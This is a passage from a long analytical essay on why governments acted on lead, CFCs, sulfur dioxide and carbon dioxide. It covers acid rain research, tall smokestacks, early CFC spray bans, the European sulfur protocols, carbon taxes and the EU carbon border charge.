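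British officials replied that halving emissions might not halve the acid, because the air might lack enough of the other chemicals that turn sulfur dioxide into acid. The state electricity company paid for a joint British and Scandinavian research program, and its chairman came to accept that British power stations were contributing to the damage. In 1986 the government agreed to install scrubbers at three large plants. The evidence seems to have influenced the decision, although Britain was also under heavy diplomatic pressure.

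The first sulfur treaty, the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, required every member to cut its sulfur by the same 30 percent, wherever that sulfur landed, and made no use of the matrix. Governments first set different targets for each country in the 1994 protocol, based on models of where sulfur fell and how much the soil and lakes there could absorb.

### Ten years of American research

The United States had a similar argument, because Midwestern power plants lay upwind of the Northeast and Canada. According to the National Academies, President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year research program on acid rain in August 1979, and Congress approved it in 1980. The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program spent about half a billion dollars.

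The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program produced much good science. Its survey found that about 4 percent of the lakes in the most sensitive parts of the country were acidic, fewer than many people had feared, and that acid rain was the main cause in most of them. The program found little sign that acid rain was killing forests, apart from red spruce on high mountains. But its final report came out after Congress had passed the 1990 law. The economist Milton Russell, in *NAPAP*, judged the program's influence on that law "virtually nil." He blamed its managers for failing to turn the research into advice that legislators could use in time, and politicians for wanting a law more than a full account of the problem.

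Russell's account fits the record better than The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain*, which presents the law as the program's legacy. Before the assessment was finished, President Bush had chosen the size of the cut and Congress was debating the bill. Other research had more influence. The Cary Institute says that the ecologist Gene Likens's measurements of rain and streams in New Hampshire, which began in 1963, linked acid rain to fossil fuels and informed the law.

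Congress was also concerned mainly with damage to lakes and forests, but most of the law's benefits have come from people breathing fewer sulfate particles. The first widely persuasive study linking such particles to early death, which followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities, appeared in 1993.

### Detecting human influence on the climate

In the summer of 1987, Benedick suggested that the United States propose an international body to assess climate science, like the one assessing ozone. Some officials who disliked environmental rules supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the scientists. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the next year. The table gives its main conclusions on whether people were warming the planet, along with the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in the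 year of each conclusion.

| Report | Conclusion | Emissions, billions of tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Natural variation could still explain the warming; clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more | 23 |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | 23 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (at least a 66 percent chance) | 26 |
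| 2007 | Warming is unequivocal, and people very likely caused most of it (at least 90 percent) | 31 |
| 2013 | People extremely likely caused most of it (at least 95 percent) | 35 |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal | 37 |

Scientists reached these conclusions by looking for what they call fingerprints. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, while more carbon dioxide warms the surface and cools the stratosphere. Researchers use climate models to simulate the pattern that each possible cause would produce, then find the combination that best matches the measurements:

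observed change = *a* × (greenhouse gas pattern) + *b* × (sun and volcano pattern) + natural variation

If *a* is clearly above zero, the researchers have detected an effect of greenhouse gases. If it is also close to 1, the effect is about as large as the models predict. The stratosphere has cooled, although ozone loss explains part of the cooling.

In 2007, Sunstein could still call the scientific consensus on climate change recent. Its newness is a better excuse for the response at Kyoto in 1997 than for the response since. Annual emissions rose about 60 percent between 1995, when the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on climate, and 2021, when it expressed no remaining doubt about that influence.

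Attributing a particular disaster to emissions is harder than attributing the warming trend, because heat waves and floods also happened before people burned coal. Scientists therefore compare how likely an event is with and without human emissions. If a heat wave would have a 1 in 200 chance each year without emissions and has a 1 in 50 chance with them, emissions have made it four times as likely. In 2004 British researchers concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people.

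This kind of answer does not identify which company's emissions caused a particular house to flood. Similarly, doctors could not tell which skin cancers came from a thinner ozone layer, let alone whose CFCs were responsible, but governments still phased out CFCs.

### Whether proof made the difference

Governments agreed to halve CFC use before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, and EPA limited lead in gasoline while the evidence against it was still weak. Regulation therefore did not require firm proof of cause. It probably did require some credible warning, since nobody proposed restricting CFCs before 1974. Proof was also not enough to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, which did not fall after 2007 even though firm evidence that they cause warming existed by then.

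Better evidence helped make existing rules stricter. The full phase-out of CFCs followed the aircraft data and the Ozone Trends Panel's report, and the sharpest cut in American gasoline lead followed the blood survey. In both cases, regulators already had the power to act and industry had alternatives. Climate scientists delivered stronger findings every few years, but governments mostly lacked such power, such alternatives, or both.

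In a 2001 speech to American physicists, Benedick said he considered the basic theory robust for both ozone and climate, but that ozone negotiators had a much clearer idea of what would happen if the theory was right. They expected deaths all over the world within decades. With climate, he said, nobody could say when or where the serious harm would come, or how bad it would be. If he is right, governments responded more to a clear picture of the damage than to proof of who was responsible.

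Neither kind of knowledge can explain why countries with the same evidence behaved differently. In early 1987 the American government wanted far deeper cuts in CFCs than European governments reading the same research. Every government receives the IPCC's reports and approves their summaries line by line, but emissions are falling in some countries and rising in others.

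## Whether those who paid were those who suffered

Countries with the same research may respond differently if the harm is closer to some than to others. A harm is closer if it happens soon, if it happens where the people who pay to prevent it live, and if those people themselves benefit from preventing it. It can be close in one way and distant in another. Taxpayers who build a sea wall against floods in 2100 are protecting their own town, but few of them will live to benefit.

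| Pollutant | Where the harm falls | How soon | Do those who pay benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in gasoline | mostly near traffic | within weeks or months | largely, since drivers and their families breathe the same air |
| Sulfur dioxide: people's lungs | near the plant and hundreds of kilometers downwind | within days | partly |
| Sulfur dioxide: lakes and forests | mostly far downwind | over years | mostly not |
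| CFCs | worldwide | over decades | largely, in rich countries |
| Carbon dioxide | worldwide, often worst in poor countries | over decades and centuries | only a little |

The harm from lead is the closest in time and place, and the harm from carbon dioxide is the most distant, as the usual explanation would predict. CFCs fit less well, because most of the skin cancers that EPA wanted to prevent were decades away and the ozone hole was over a continent with no permanent residents.

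### Personal, perceptible and practical

Susan Solomon, the chemist who helped explain the ozone hole, argues in her 2024 book *Solvable* that societies fix environmental problems when people feel personally threatened, can perceive the problem, and believe there are practical solutions. She told Dan Drollette in *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023) that it is "not good enough" for a threat to feel personal only because of one's grandchildren.

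Ozone loss was personal because it caused skin cancer, and perceptible because anyone could understand a satellite image of a hole. It was practical to deal with because people could switch to roll-on deodorant. Smog was visible and made it hard to breathe. Times Higher Education's *Susan Solomon* retells Solomon's story of Marge Levee, a Los Angeles mother whose daughter had a severe asthma attack in 1957. Levee and other well-off mothers founded the campaign Stamp Out Smog. Solomon gives some of the credit for action on lead to the civil rights movement, which drew attention to how much harder lead hit minority neighborhoods.

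Solomon thinks climate change now meets all three conditions. In MIT News' *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*, she points to deadly heat waves, flooding around Boston and the growth of renewable energy. She expects about 3°C of warming, compared with 4°C if the world had carried on as it was in 2000.

Drollette objected that rising seas are obvious on a low Pacific island but not far inland. Solomon replied that people now see pictures of disasters in other countries, and that more Americans in every state regard climate change as a real risk. But pictures of disasters elsewhere make the problem perceptible without making it personal. Solomon also conceded that fossil fuel companies have much more invested in their product than CFC makers did, an obstacle outside her three conditions. The historian Benjamin Franta centers his account on that obstacle,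 arguing that from the late 1980s oil producers exaggerated scientific uncertainty, manipulated economic analysis and promoted false solutions. If so, companies partly shape what the public perceives and considers practical.

Solomon's conditions are also easy to satisfy in hindsight. She counts a problem as perceptible if people can at least understand it. Lead therefore counts even though nobody could see it, as does ozone loss, which nobody had yet measured when Americans gave up CFC sprays. Her book draws on five successes, so it can't show how many problems met the conditions and went unsolved.

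### Skin cancer and city children

In 1971, scientists estimated that losing 1 percent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. When Molina and Rowland published their warning three years later, Americans could connect spray cans with a disease they already feared. Sunstein explains their reaction by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and it threatened sunbathing, a favorite pastime. People also readily grasped the idea of losing a protective shield, and giving up spray cans required little sacrifice. Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to seek strong controls.

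Sunstein reports that the public in most European countries showed little interest in ozone until later in the 1980s, although Europeans were just as vulnerable to skin cancer and could buy the same roll-on deodorants. A personal threat and an easy remedy were therefore not enough to make the public care. The much heavier American news coverage may explain the difference.

The focus on skin cancer also hid how many people the treaty would help. Sunstein gives rough estimates, based on a Canadian study, that it would prevent 20.6 million cases of skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataracts worldwide between 1987 and 2060. Dark skin does not protect against cataracts as it does against skin cancer, so people in developing countries had more to gain than the American debate suggested.

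Leaded gasoline did its harm even closer to the source. Much of the lead settled near the road, so a city's drivers were poisoning the city's own children. Blood lead levels also fall soon after lead in gasoline does, so politicians who restricted leaded gasoline could expect results before the next election. But the harm was unequal within a city, because commuters could drive home to a quiet suburb while poorer families lived beside the busiest roads.

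For about fifty years, this closeness did little to get lead out of gasoline, because a child with a moderate amount of lead in the blood doesn't look ill. Children's blood tests helped to justify the strict limits of the 1980s. Solomon told Drollette that the tests persuaded people to give up leaded gasoline, but EPA wrote its first rule before the national blood survey had begun. Solomon's book also praises the Young Lords, a former Puerto Rican street gang that protested against lead poisoning in New York tenements, where the lead came mainly from old paint.

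### Sending the smoke downwind

American power companies showed how a rule that protects only a plant's neighbors can move pollution instead of reducing it. In the early 1970s EPA limited the concentration of sulfur dioxide, and officials checked compliance with monitors at ground level. A company could meet the limit by emitting less or by building a taller smokestack. Winds are generally faster higher up, so smoke from a tall stack spreads out before it reaches the ground, and nearby monitors detect less of it. The plant emits as much as before, and the gas has more time to turn into acid and sulfate particles.

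Utilities built more than 400 tall stacks to meet these local limits, according to Schmalensee and Stavins. GAO's *Air Quality* (2011), which counts only stacks of at least 500 feet, reports an increase from 2 in 1970 to more than 180 in 1985. The tallest, at the Rockport plant in Indiana, rises 1,038 feet. About a third of the 284 tall stacks operating in 2010 were in five states along the Ohio River valley, and the prevailing winds carried their smoke east. Each state issued its own plants' permits, so people in New York or Vermont could not vote for the officials who regulated the plants upwind. The Washington Examiner's *Smokestacks in other states taint D.C. air* describes the same problem in the capital.

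In 1977 Congress tried to remove the incentive. Some height is useful, because air swirling around a building can drag smoke to the ground. One formula that regulators adopted for a reasonable height is the height of the nearest large building plus one and a half times its height or width, whichever is less. For a building 200 feet tall and 300 feet wide, that gives

200 + 1.5 × 200 = 500 feet

A company could still build an 800-foot stack, but the state had to set the emission limit as if the stack were 500 feet tall. The law did not require companies to clean the smoke from existing stacks. In 2010, 56 percent of the boilers connected to tall stacks still had no scrubber.

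Schmalensee and Stavins go too far in calling acid rain largely a consequence of the local limits, since hardly any stacks were that tall when Gene Likens began his measurements in New Hampshire in 1963. The experts GAO consulted could not isolate the effect of stack height, because weather also matters and hot smoke from a short stack can rise above cooler smoke from a tall one. Still, the same companies were emitting the same gas, and people near the plants got relief almost twenty years before Congress passed a law to protect the lakes downwind. Distance probably explains part of that gap, although a tall stack also spared a company the expense of a scrubber.

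### A law for lakes that mostly helped lungs

Congress finally acted in 1990 to protect lakes and forests that most Americans would never visit. Some economists expected the sulfur program's benefits to roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins compiled later estimates, in billions of 2000 dollars a year. The individual benefits do not add up exactly to the total.

| Benefit or cost | Billions of dollars a year |
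|---|---|
| Fewer early deaths | 50 to 100 |
| Less illness | 3 to 7 |
| Clearer views in parks and other recreation areas | 2 to 3 |
| Clearer views at home | 2 to 3 |
| Healthier lakes and forests | 0.5 |
| All benefits | 59 to 116 |
| Costs | 0.5 to 2 |

More than 95 percent of the benefits come from reducing fine sulfate particles in the air. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute that whole share to health, but in their table health accounts for a little over 90 percent and clearer views for most of the rest. The benefit to nature is small, partly because acidified lakes and soils recover more slowly than scientists had expected. That benefit may not cover the program's cost by these figures, although one study of the Adirondacks suggests that it does.

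Most of the evidence that particles from power plants harm people's health came after the acid rain law was passed. Americans therefore paid higher electricity bills to prevent a distant harm they had heard about, and also prevented a much larger one in their own lungs. Many of them lived close enough to the plants to breathe the smoke, so they gained more than they knew. Living near a harm seems to affect policy only when people are aware of it, and people can also care about damage far from home.

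### Whether richer countries clean up nearby pollution first

If people mainly cut the pollution that harms them, countries should clean up local pollutants before global ones as they grow richer. Economists have looked for this pattern with the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once it is rich enough. They usually fit an equation such as

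ln *E* = *a* + *b* ln *Y* + *c* (ln *Y*)²

where *E* is emissions per person and *Y* is income per person. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, emissions peak when ln *Y* = −*b*/2*c*. With invented values of 4 for *b* and −0.2 for *c*, the peak comes when ln *Y* is 10, or at an income of about $22,000.

*The environmental Kuznets curve* (1997) compared many kinds of environmental damage across countries and found that only local air pollutants had meaningful peaks as income rose. Damage that was more global or indirect either kept growing with income or peaked at such high incomes that the estimates were very uncertain.

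Later work has made this pattern look less reliable. *Modeling the Emissions-Income Relationship Using Long-Run Growth Rates* (Anjum, Burke and colleagues, 2014) found no significant peak for either carbon or sulfur emissions in its full sample. Sulfur emissions tended to fall over time regardless of income growth, perhaps because rules and cleaner technology spread from country to country. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (David Stern, 2015; not the Stern who reviewed climate costs for the British government) found that economic growth by itself raised both kinds of emissions, although particulate concentrations in the air did follow the curve. Concentrations can fall even when emissions don't, as happened when tall stacks cleaned the air around power plants without reducing what they emitted.

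Average incomes can mislead too. *Economic growth and environmental degradation* pointed out that most people are much poorer than the world average, so most countries were further from any peak than the average suggested. Its simulations projected that global sulfur emissions would still be rising in 2025. They have fallen instead, in large part because China began cutting its own while still much poorer than the United States had been in 1970, so government policy evidently mattered more than income.

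For carbon dioxide, economists disagree about whether the equation works at all. Income and emissions both rose for most of the past 150 years, and any two rising series can look related even if neither affects the other. *Efficient Estimation by Fully Modified GLS* (2019) tested data from 1870 to 2014 and rejected the usual curve. *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Stern, 2014) concluded that the statistical evidence for such curves was not robust. *The two sides of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2022) found that researchers still disagreed and had extended the term to many different things. Even a reliable difference between local and global pollutants would not prove that closeness was the cause, because local pollutants are often cheaper to remove.

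### Harm to other countries and later generations

The United States produced 29 percent of the carbon dioxide that countries emitted between 1850 and 2002, and India produced only about 2 percent. Yet Nordhaus and Boyer expected warming to cost India a far larger share of its income. Africa, which produced less than 4 percent of the world's emissions in 2003, stood to lose 3.9 percent of its income. Newer damage estimates are generally higher, but they still show poor, hot countries suffering most. Sunstein notes that an agreement is most likely when the largest polluters are also the main victims. Western Europe came closest to being both, and it has cut its emissions more than most.

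Delay makes distant harm count for even less. At a discount rate of *r*, damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts as *D*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. In this invented example, a ton of one pollutant does $100 of damage immediately, as sulfur roughly does, while a ton of another does $1 a year for a century. The last column assumes that only a seventh of the slow damage falls on the country that pays for the cut, close to the American share in the official estimates from Trump's first term.

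| Discount rate | Immediate damage | Slow damage, worldwide | Slow damage, paying country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $100 | $100 | $14 |
| 2 percent | $100 | $43 | $6 |
| 3 percent | $100 | $32 | $5 |
| 7 percent | $100 | $14 | $2 |

If preventing either ton costs $40, preventing the first is worthwhile at any discount rate. Preventing the second is worthwhile for the world only at a discount rate of about 2 percent or less, and never for a country that counts only its own benefits.

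One reason to discount future benefits is that later generations will probably be richer. Sunstein adds that spending heavily now could leave them with less wealth. But even if the average person is better off, the people warming hurts most may be poorer than the Americans who would pay to prevent it. The choice of discount rate is also partly political, and it matters more for carbon than it did for ozone, because the benefits of protecting the ozone layer exceeded the costs by a far wider margin.

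Even with a low discount rate, cutting carbon would be politically difficult, because leaders can promise voters only slower warming, not a cooler climate. Burning less coal does bring some quick benefits, because it also reduces sulfate particles, and people living near the power plants are among those who gain most. This benefit is greatest where plants have no scrubbers, and much smaller in countries that have already cut most of their sulfur emissions.

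## Countries that acted before any treaty

The United States and Sweden banned CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and Finland taxed carbon seven years before Kyoto. A prisoner's dilemma does not explain these early moves, because in one no country has reason to restrict a pollutant before the others do. Suppose there are twenty similar countries, and a ban in any one of them costs that country $10 million a year and prevents $2 million of damage in each of the twenty. The first country to act loses $8 million a year, while the other nineteen gain $38 million between them by free riding, which means benefiting from its ban without adopting their own. Its ban may even make them less willing to act, because they have less damage left to prevent.

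A country that acts early can change the calculation for others by showing them what a rule costs. If the ban turns out to cost $1 million instead of $10 million, each of the other nineteen countries would gain $1 million by copying it, with or without a treaty. A rule can also change what companies want. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues that firms that must obey a costly rule at home have a reason to join environmentalists in demanding the same rule for their foreign competitors. Countries that already have a rule can also negotiate as a bloc, since they share a position and would pay little more if others accepted it.

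### The first bans on CFC sprays

Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in June 1975, the month of Johnson Wax's announcement, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The ban, which is still in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use* (2021), covered almost every CFC spray sold in the state after March 1, 1977, wherever it was made. New York required warning labels, and legislators introduced bills in about a dozen states. Consumers were already switching away from CFC sprays. CFC releases from American sprays fell by about two fifths before any federal limit took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

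When US federal agencies proposed a national ban on CFC sprays in May 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission published EPA's estimates of the cost. The spray industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. The ranges overlap, so consumers' savings might have offset the industry's losses even if the ban did nothing for the ozone layer.

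Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) calls Sweden the first country to act because it announced its ban on January 23, 1978, two months before the American agencies issued theirs. But the American ban took effect sooner. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October 1978, while Sweden's restrictions began in June 1979. Norway also adopted a ban, as did Canada, which had first persuaded manufacturers to cut back voluntarily. These bans showed that people could do without CFCs in deodorant, but they didn't help refrigerator makers do without them.

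The 95 percent fall in the use of CFCs in sprays cut total American use by nearly half, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), but by 1985 other uses had grown enough to cancel the reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs.

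European factories kept supplying their own markets while American sales fell, which gave them a larger share of a smaller total of CFC sales. Little of this gain was leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to an unrestricted place. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers, and European factories did not take over filling American spray cans.

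### Asking the world to copy the rule

According to Sunstein, members of the American delegation to the international talks said in 1982 that they would not have supported the ban on CFC sprays in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. The next year, under a new head of EPA, the United States changed course and asked other countries to adopt the same ban. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they had already banned the sprays.

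American CFC makers at first opposed the proposal, contrary to what DeSombre's argument would suggest, because they feared it would lead to more controls at home. They had already lost most of their spray business and could not win it back by imposing the same loss on Europeans. They began to support world limits only in 1986, when they expected strict American rules on refrigerants and foams, the markets they still had. Firms seem to have less reason to want a rule abroad when it has already destroyed their market at home than when it threatens a market they still have.

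The countries with spray bans formed a bloc. Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States submitted a joint text, UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1984), and Finland and Switzerland later worked with them in what diplomats called the Toronto Group. A European Community paper, EEC (1985), summarizes two of the group's options. Each country would either limit CFCs for sprays, including exports, to 20 percent of their highest past level, or ban all but essential spray uses. Neither option restricted CFCs in refrigerators, foams or solvents, which were the growing uses in the United States.

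The Community instead wanted to cap the capacity of CFC factories, as it had already done at home in 1980. Its factories had so much spare capacity that they could have kept increasing production for years under such a cap. Each side proposed a rule it already followed. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits. The six countries had to settle for a nonbinding proposal, UNEP's *Proposal by Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States* (1985), which urged governments to control CFC emissions, "especially in aerosols."

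The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total use of CFCs relative to its 1986 level, rather than adopting either side's rule. This put the countries that had acted early at a disadvantage. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in a report for the US Department of Energy, pointed out that other countries could make their first cuts simply by restricting sprays, an option the United States had used up in 1978. The bloc's main achievement was probably keeping limits on the agenda until better science and DuPont's change of position made agreement possible.

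### Whether the early cuts were generous

Countries may have cut CFCs early simply because it was in their own interest. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this with data on CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In their theory, each country takes other countries' cuts as given and reduces its emissions until cutting another ton would cost it more than it would gain. People in richer countries can afford to pay more for protection, so those countries should cut more. Murdoch and Sandler found that cuts rose almost in proportion to national income and concluded that the cuts matched self-interest. If so, the first treaty targets may only have formalized cuts that countries would have made anyway.

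Ulrich Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that the emissions data Murdoch and Sandler had used were largely estimates and showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. The link between income and cuts disappeared when Wagner used the reported figures, so the method of estimation seems to have created it. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, and that their data were that information. This is a reasonable defense for how governments judged one another's emissions, but a weaker one for how they judged their own, since they should have had better figures for those than an outside database provided.

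Other economists also doubt that self-interest was the whole story. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did more than record what countries would have done alone. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, rejected free riding as an explanation for countries' decisions on whether to ratify the treaty. These studies provide little evidence about the 1978 bans. The low price of butane and hand pumps is better evidence of self-interest in those bans than regression results.

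### How Sweden made acid rain an international issue

Sweden's acid rain came largely from abroad, so Sweden had to persuade other countries that they shared the problem. A few weeks after Odén's newspaper article of October 1967, a Swedish minister raised acid rain at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and got little response. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes a later meeting of the OECD's air pollution committee, where most members thought sulfur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller smokestacks would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was close to losing the argument when he reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. The committee then agreed to look into acid rain.

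Sweden hosted the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972 and presented a study of its own sulfur problem. A team led by the meteorologist Bert Bolin estimated how much of the sulfur came from abroad, how many deaths it caused and what controls would cost. The team projected that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would become critically acidic within fifty years if emissions continued on the same trend.

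The OECD was by then measuring how sulfur crossed borders, but it had no members in Eastern Europe, where much of the sulfur came from. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev unintentionally solved this problem in 1975, when he proposed all-European conferences on the environment, transport and energy. Sprinz (1992), in *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements*, writes that Brezhnev wanted to draw attention away from the Soviet human rights record. Norway and Sweden took up the proposal and moved the issue to a United Nations body that included both sides of the Cold War. This led to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no targets because West Germany and Britain would not accept any. West Germany insisted that countries be required to use the best technology only where it was "economically feasible."

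### Germany's dying forests

Two years later, West Germans began to fear for their own trees. The soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich had concluded from long-term measurements that acid was releasing aluminum in forest soil, which could damage roots. Der Spiegel's *The Forest is Dying* (1981) quoted Ulrich as saying that the first great forests would die within five years and that nobody could save them. Early results from a forest survey seemed to support the warnings, and the new Green party was gaining votes. At a second Stockholm conference, in 1982, the West German government announced that it would make power plants clean their smoke. Its 1983 rules required large plants to install scrubbers or close.

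The Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and West Germany then asked other countries to promise to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels. Sprinz describes the number as arbitrary, but it had to be large enough to matter and small enough to attract members. Canada, which wanted to embarrass the United States into acting, hosted a meeting in March 1984 at which ten countries made the pledge. The Soviet Union and several of its allies soon joined this "30% Club," and in July 1985 its members turned the pledge into the Helsinki Protocol.

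East Germany signed the sulfur protocol but never passed a law to carry it out. Poland refused to sign because it knew it could not afford the cuts. The United States, which had acted early on CFC sprays, also stayed out. Britain complained that a base year of 1980 gave it no credit for sulfur it had cut in the 1970s. The 1986 base year for CFC cuts similarly gave the United States no credit for its spray ban.

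West Germany also pressed the European Community to adopt its power plant rules, which would have imposed the same costs on its competitors and created customers for German scrubbers. German and Swedish firms became major exporters of the equipment. The Community's 1988 directive was a compromise that gave each country its own target and let Ireland, Greece and Portugal increase their emissions. Britain had agreed in 1986 to put scrubbers on only three plants, but under the directive it accepted a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2003. In the 1994 sulfur protocol it promised an 80 percent cut by 2010. By 1994 its newly privatized power companies were already replacing coal with gas to save money.

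### What happened to the trees

The forests did not die. The botanist Otto Kandler, in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, reviewed ten years of German surveys and found no increase in the number of dying trees. Timber inventories showed forests growing faster than before. In Baden-Württemberg, which includes the Black Forest, the timber stock, yearly growth and harvest in public forests had all risen by almost 20 percent in twenty years. A study of 7,016 sites linked thin foliage to tree age, altitude and fast-draining soil, but not to air pollution.

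The annual surveys had made the problem look larger than it was. They counted a tree as slightly damaged if it was missing more than a tenth of its leaves or needles, but nobody had measured normal leaf loss before the alarm. Foresters in the 1920s had reported similar thinning after dry summers, and more recent Swiss monitoring described by Waldwissen also shows the worst thinning after storms and hot summers. Sulfur dioxide did kill conifers on the mountain ridge between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, downwind of plants that burned very dirty coal. Newspapers often used photographs of those trees to illustrate the supposed death of forests everywhere.

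Germany's sulfur cuts are unlikely to explain why its forests survived. The faster growth began long before the 1983 rules, and Kandler found no link between the forests' condition and pollution even in the 1985 data, when most power plants had yet to install scrubbers. Grennfelt and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the acid rain campaign, agree that the alarms were often exaggerated. West Germany changed sides largely because of a mistaken forecast, but its cuts still helped Scandinavian lakes and spared a great many people from breathing sulfate.

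### Whether the sulfur protocol changed anything

European sulfur emissions have fallen by 80 percent or more since their peak around 1980 to 1990, but the early movers' treaty, the Helsinki Protocol, may not have caused the fall. *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) compared members of the protocol with nonmembers among 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and found no significant effect from either the protocol or its 1994 successor.

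Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, thought this method had hidden the treaty's effect. The earlier study had let each country follow its own curved trend over the whole period, so a cut in sulfur caused by the treaty would have looked like part of that trend. Isaksen instead used synthetic control, as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes, to match each member with nonmembers from around the world. She left out Germany and the countries most affected by the Soviet collapse. Members' emissions were 23 percent below the comparison group's in 1985 and 22 percent below in 1990.

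Almost the whole gap therefore opened before the protocol existed. When Isaksen measured from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. She argues that governments acted early because they expected a treaty, and perhaps because they expected it to count cuts from 1980. She acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to join. That is plausible for France, which was replacing coal- and oil-fired power stations with nuclear plants in those years. The findings fit the explanation that members had already decided to cut emissions at least as well as the explanation that the treaty changed their decisions.

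### Europe puts a price on carbon

Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, followed by Sweden and Norway in 1991 and Denmark in 1992, but the tax did not spread much further. Sweden soon cut its rate for manufacturers by three quarters because it feared losing them to foreign competitors. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax for the whole Community, but only if other rich countries, such as the United States and Japan, did the same. They did not, and the member governments never agreed to the tax.

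The European Union instead capped emissions from power plants and large factories in 2005 and let their owners trade allowances. By 2024 those emissions were about half their 2005 level, though most of the fall came from electricity, where subsidized wind and solar power also displaced coal. Makers of steel, cement and other traded goods received most of their allowances free, to keep them from moving abroad. Like Sweden's discount, this protected European producers without giving anyone else a reason to cut emissions.

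The Union's border charge, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is meant to replace that protection. Since January 1, 2026, importers of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have had to account for the carbon dioxide released in making them. Importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year are exempt. No importer has paid yet, because the certificates for 2026 are due to go on sale only in February 2027. The charge per tonne of product is roughly

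charge = (*e* − *f* × *b*) × *p*

where *e* is the emissions from making the imported tonne, *b* is a benchmark for an efficient European producer, *f* is the share of that benchmark which European producers still get free, and *p* is the European carbon price. The example assumes that a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and that the price is €75. The free shares follow the schedule that the Union adopted in 2023.

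| Year | Free share | Emissions the importer pays for | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5 percent | 0.64 tonnes | €48 |
| 2030 | 51.5 percent | 1.28 tonnes | €96 |
| 2034 | none | 2 tonnes | €150 |

Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home from the European Union's carbon charge on imports. A government whose companies sell to Europe can therefore introduce its own carbon price and collect money that would otherwise go to the European Union. Turkey, which sells Europe a lot of steel and cement, passed a law in 2025 providing for its own carbon market. China extended its market from power plants to steel, cement and aluminum that year, although it had long planned to do so. India and Russia have attacked the charge as disguised protectionism. Since the charge applies only to exports to Europe, a steelmaker can send its cleanest steel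 there and sell the rest elsewhere.

### China sells the substitutes

Cheap solar panels have spread faster than carbon prices, and they too began with a country that acted early. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. This was a poor way to cut German emissions, because the panels were expensive and Germany is not very sunny. But it created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply it. As they expanded, prices fell and many of their German competitors went bankrupt. German households had paid for a policy that helped make solar power cheap worldwide. The theory of free riding predicts that countries will not pay for benefits that go mostly to others, but German politicians had also hoped for a large export industry.

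China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and around three quarters of its batteries. Its government supported these industries because it wanted exports, cleaner city air and less dependence on imported oil. China also began building more coal power in 2024 than in any year for about a decade. Other countries can buy Chinese panels without sharing China's motives or caring about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. The main resistance to Chinese exports comes from countries with rival manufacturers. The United States has put a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union has added smaller duties.

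### When restraint only moves the pollution

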